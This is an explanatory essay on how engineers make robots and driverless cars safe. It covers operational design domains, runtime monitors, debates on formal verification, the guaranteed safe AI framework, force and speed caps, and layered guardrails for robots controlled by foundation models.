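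In many warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelves and find their position by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor. People keep out while the robots are moving. Smith noted that some domains are orderly enough for computers, and these warehouses are orderly because people made them so. In Jackson's terms, engineers usually correct the environment assumptions, $E$, to fit the world, but they can also rebuild the world to satisfy them.

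However, the robot can do only what the enclosure allows. A family won't wait behind a fence while a robot clears the table, but they may already own a similar enclosed machine, a dishwasher. A switch in its door stops the water when the door is opened, and its program contains nothing about kitchens.

A driverless car can't be fenced in, so its makers limit it to an operational design domain, such as certain streets in daylight without snow. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that most of the driving systems under consideration for public roads depend on a carefully drawn domain, because specifying good behaviour becomes unmanageable without one. Specifying it is still hard within a domain. Under the British Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in, but the rule gives no distance. They also shouldn't pull out in a way that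 makes another driver slow down, but whether that happens depends partly on the other driver, and a domain in a city can't exclude other people.

### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's standard ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed. The specification may omit a case, a trained network may perform badly in some conditions, or people may misuse the car in foreseeable ways. Uber's lack of a rule for pedestrians away from crossings is a hazard of this second kind.

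The newer standard, which concerns road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The cups from the two parties illustrate all four combinations.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Carrying a cup with a tight lid | Carrying an open, full cup |
| Unknown | Carrying a cup with a sticker on it | Carrying a full cup with a loose lid, before the second party |

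Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or by excluding the scenario from the domain. They look for unknown ones by driving many miles, varying simulated scenes at random and studying accidents. Once they find a hazard, they can deal with it as they do the known ones. They need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to show that no unknown hazards are left, which nobody could do.

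Some of that evidence can be statistical. Suppose a test fleet has met 10,000 situations, and 20 kinds of situation came up exactly once. The chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is then about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It lets engineers judge how much they are missing without knowing what it is. But the estimate depends on what testers count as a kind, so a tester who files every cup with a lid under "lidded cup" will record nothing new at the second party.

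Test mileage is also limited as evidence of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower takes about three million failure-free miles. They add that the estimate may stop being valid if human drivers get used to driverless cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The car would then be driving in untested conditions, even on the same streets.

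### How can a machine tell that it has left its domain?

A restricted domain protects people only if the machine responds sensibly when it reaches the domain's edge. Engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether the domain's assumptions still hold. Some checks are simple, such as comparing a car's position with a map. Others compare a model's predictions with sensor readings. If the brakes slow the car only half as much as its model predicts, the road is probably icy, even if no sensor measures ice.

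The cell test also applies to monitors. If a situation inside the domain and one outside it produce the same readings, no monitor can distinguish them, so a domain limit is of little use to a machine that can't measure the quantity being limited. A limit of two millimetres of standing water might have been sensible for the A320's braking logic at Warsaw, but the braking computers had no reading of water depth.

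Monitors that compare predictions with sensor readings can find errors in the robot's model of what will happen, but not in its model of what people want. They would not detect a mistake if the robot threw away a tax form that someone wanted to keep.

False alarms are a practical problem. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000 will interrupt the machine about every 2.8 hours. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking because of false alarms, and other engineers may be tempted to do the same.

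Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a driverless car to have a backup system with a smaller core specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. But even weak assumptions can be false. Cruise's taxi was following a cautious routine when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

### What does a proof about a physical machine establish?

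In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification could not guarantee how a program would perform, as its supporters claimed it could. People can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is abstract. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, which people know about only through experience, and so never with certainty. He concluded that people had little to gain and much to lose by seeking such guarantees.

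Computer scientists responded with angry letters. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute a year later in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Three defenders of verification, Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith and a different Young), had replied that the gap between program and machine is small if the description goes down to the logic gates. They granted that physical gates sometimes malfunction, but argued that anyone who denied that mathematics can usefully describe them would have to give up physical science too. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal had asked for an overview, held that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error can't occur.

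Barwise thought the defenders had conceded too much by calling their field a science instead of mathematics. Applied mathematics can yield truths about physical things. If the axioms are true of a thing, so are the theorems, and if a model matches a thing in the respects that matter, theorems about the model match facts about the thing. Usually nobody can prove that these conditions hold, but people can have excellent evidence that they do. Barwise called confusing a model with what it models the *Fallacy of Identification*. Verifiers commit it when they treat a theorem about a model as a theorem about the computer. Fetzer commits it by identifying the proofs that mathematicians write with the formal objects that logicians use to model them.

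Hoare wrote in 1969 that people can find out all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" by deduction from its text. Barwise left out the quoted words when he cited this claim, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to object. Barwise answered that the missing words didn't settle anything, because "environment" could mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

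Barwise was optimistic about proofs that a program carries out its algorithm, since people build computers and understand them well. He was much less optimistic about proofs for a whole computer system, which has users and a job to do in the world. Many faults come from situations that nobody anticipated. A full proof would need a model of the users, including their beliefs, desires and physical abilities, and he wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

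Fetzer was right that no proof about a physical machine is unconditional, but such proofs can still be useful, just as an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge is. A proof that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed relies on a model of motors and gears, which can be very accurate. A proof that the robot never harms anyone would need a model of the family, which is much harder to get right. Smith's phrase "relative consistency" fits both proofs, but the first deserves much more trust.

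### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, hope to obtain guarantees for much more capable systems. Their approach, called *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

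The guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than rule violations out, like the standards that regulators apply to aircraft and nuclear plants. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that theory can bring large gains over trial and error. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with a better theory of engineering, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

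They expect the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. A world model, they answer, needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, and it can allow for its own errors. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that a plan is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps. Then the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

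$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a robot takes one step a second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, an hour of clearing the table has at least a 99.6% chance of being safe. If the robot does this for an hour every day, the guaranteed chance of a full year without harm falls to 27%. The true chance could be far higher, since most errors in a model harm nobody. The guarantee also requires an estimate of $\varepsilon$. The designers of the Thule radar hadn't thought of the moon, so they couldn't have estimated how often their model would be wrong about it.

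They also reply that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models are too. This may be true of superhuman planners, but the argument doesn't cover ordinary robots, which can run somebody over without an accurate model of the world.

Their best answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. With the warehouse robot, for example, trying to write a proof exposed the unstated assumption that walls don't move. This worked because the model already contained walls. A model that didn't include the moon wouldn't have prompted anyone to write an assumption about it.

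### Does this only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof based on a world model requires somebody to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Another critic points to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee about the onboard software but none covering the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer.

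*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. A model that allows for everything the world might do, and perhaps more, is a *sound over-approximation*. Any plan that is safe under every possibility in such a model is also safe in the world.

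How useful an over-approximation is depends on what the model has to cover. An upper limit on how far someone can walk in half a second is easy to set without knowing where she wants to go. A commenter on the same defence asks what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like, and there is no obvious answer. A model can also allow for too many possibilities to be useful. If it assumes that any piece of paper might matter to somebody, the robot's only provably safe plan is to leave all the papers on the table.

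The defence also describes a way to shorten proofs. An advanced controller chooses the robot's movements, and the verifier checks only that a simpler, more conservative controller could still bring the robot to a safe state over the next few steps. A robot carrying a pan of soup could then take any route, as long as it could still put the pan down safely at every point. A monitor would switch to the simpler controller if the readings stopped matching the model. One critic remarks that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The objection to the word "guarantee" is reasonable, but the monitor is there because the guarantee covers only the model.

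*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the limits of verification are fundamental and not merely practical, and relates them to Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. This matters less to engineers than it might seem, because they can reject any design they can't verify and so don't need a method that can certify every safe machine.

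### What has come of it so far

Most of the recent effort has gone into software. ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into a programme called *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA earlier described the programme's aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI systems, with guarantees like those expected in nuclear power and passenger aviation. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, by programme director Nora Ammann, describes an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products quickly. The programme still covers physical systems under computer control, but its current call is for security-critical software. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. As Barwise noted, the models are good in these areas.

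Robots that run on trained networks are harder to verify. One method, reachability analysis, works out every state a system could get into, but *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) reports that it doesn't scale easily to the large networks that now control robots. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these properties usually have no mathematical form.

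Language models can draft the formal descriptions, but *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually got the syntax right, while whether it got the meaning right remained an open question. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes robots that learn a formally analysable world model and correct it as they work. This could help in changing surroundings, but it is still a research proposal.

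Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a household robot shows how much is missing. The specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the world model consists of varied home layouts and constraints on the robot, but nobody has yet worked these out in detail.

### Caps on force, speed and reach

Instead of proving that a robot will never push someone too hard, engineers can make it unable to push hard. Standards for *collaborative robots*, which share a workspace with people, include limits on force and pressure. These depend on the part of the body, and they are stricter when the robot traps a hand against a table than when it bumps into the hand and moves on. Another method is to make the robot slow down or stop as people approach. In simplified form, the distance it must keep is

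$$d \ge v\,(t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{stop}}) + b$$

where $v$ is the fastest speed at which a person might approach, the two times are how long the robot takes to react and to stop, and $b$ is how far it travels before it has stopped. If $v$ is 2 metres per second, the times add up to half a second and $b$ is 0.2 metres, the robot must keep 1.2 metres away. This is a sound over-approximation of a person, and it needs no theory of what she wants. But in a small kitchen somebody is nearly always closer than that, so a household robot would have to rely mainly on being weak and slow.

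A speed limit often depends on software and sensors. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes limits on speed, force and reach that don't depend on the state of the software. They would work like a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever the cause. On a robot, such limits might be a motor too weak to crush a finger, a clutch that slips, or an arm too short to reach the stove.

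Young gives two theoretical reasons for wanting such limits. One is the claim that no specification can fully capture harm, which goes too far, as the cup example showed. The other is a proof that, in a simplified model, checking whether a set of ambiguous terms has any consistent interpretation is NP-complete. Problems in this class have no known method that is fast in every case, though many practical cases are easy. The proposal doesn't really need either argument, because software sometimes makes mistakes, and that is reason enough for the limits. Young has not built or tested the hardware.

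A cap reduces what people have to specify. If an arm is too weak to injure anyone by pressing, nobody needs to define how hard it may press. But a cap limits only the energy the robot supplies, and a robot can also release energy already stored in its surroundings. The figures below assume that the arm's moving mass is 5 kilograms.

| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| The arm moves at 0.5 metres per second | 0.6 |
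| The arm moves at 1 metre per second | 2.5 |
| A full cup weighing 0.4 kilograms falls from a table 0.75 metres high | 2.9 |
| 0.3 kilograms of tea cools from 90 to 37 degrees | about 67,000 |

Halving a robot arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which is why speed limits work so well against collisions. They do little to prevent burns from spilled tea, because tipping a cup takes almost no force and even the part of the tea's heat that reaches someone's skin could cause a serious burn.

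A simple force limit also fails to protect people if the robot is holding a knife. A push of 20 newtons with a flat fingertip of 1 square centimetre produces a pressure of 0.2 newtons per square millimetre. The same push with a knife tip of 0.1 square millimetres produces 1,000 times that pressure. The standards' pressure limits account for this, but only if the engineers know what the robot will be holding.

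Capping a robot's force and energy doesn't prevent harms that require little of either, such as handing someone the wrong medicine, throwing away a tax form or leaving the front door open. Caps can also prevent a robot from helping, since an arm too weak to hurt anyone is also too weak to lift a person who has fallen.

### Three lines of defence

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a Science Robotics paper whose senior author is George Pappas, deals with harms that depend on context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the paper's argument. Pappas's example is that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. According to Robey, shutting down at preset limits was often enough for robots in the past, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Robots that take many kinds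 of input and respond to whatever is around them need more than that.

The researchers recommend three lines of defence:

- explicit written rules for the AI system, such as a constitution in its prompt
- safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement
- training data that shows when an action is safe and when it isn't

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that checks outside the trained network matter because, when developers have only trained safety into the network, nothing stops a bad decision from becoming a movement. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) uses a final layer as this check, which keeps movements within fixed constraints with little loss of performance. The paper reports that this layer requires expert knowledge of each task, and that writing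 all the constraints by hand can be demanding.

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic formulas for the current scene. The robot's planner can't influence this model. A second program then adjusts the robot's plan to satisfy the formulas. If a rule forbids endangering children and a child is at the table, a formula might forbid pouring there until the child has left. The formula can't make up for anything the language model misses or gets wrong about the scene.

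Several layers are better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail together. If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in 100 and the misses are independent, only one in a million gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same camera image of a white tablet that looks like any other, they may all miss the same mistake. The A320's two spoiler conditions also failed together.

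For the medicine, changing the setting works better. A pharmacy can print a barcode on each packet, and the robot can refuse to hand over any packet whose code doesn't match the patient's prescription. The robot then doesn't need to understand drugs. The pharmacy still has to put the right tablets in the packet, but a pharmacist can check that before the robot receives it.
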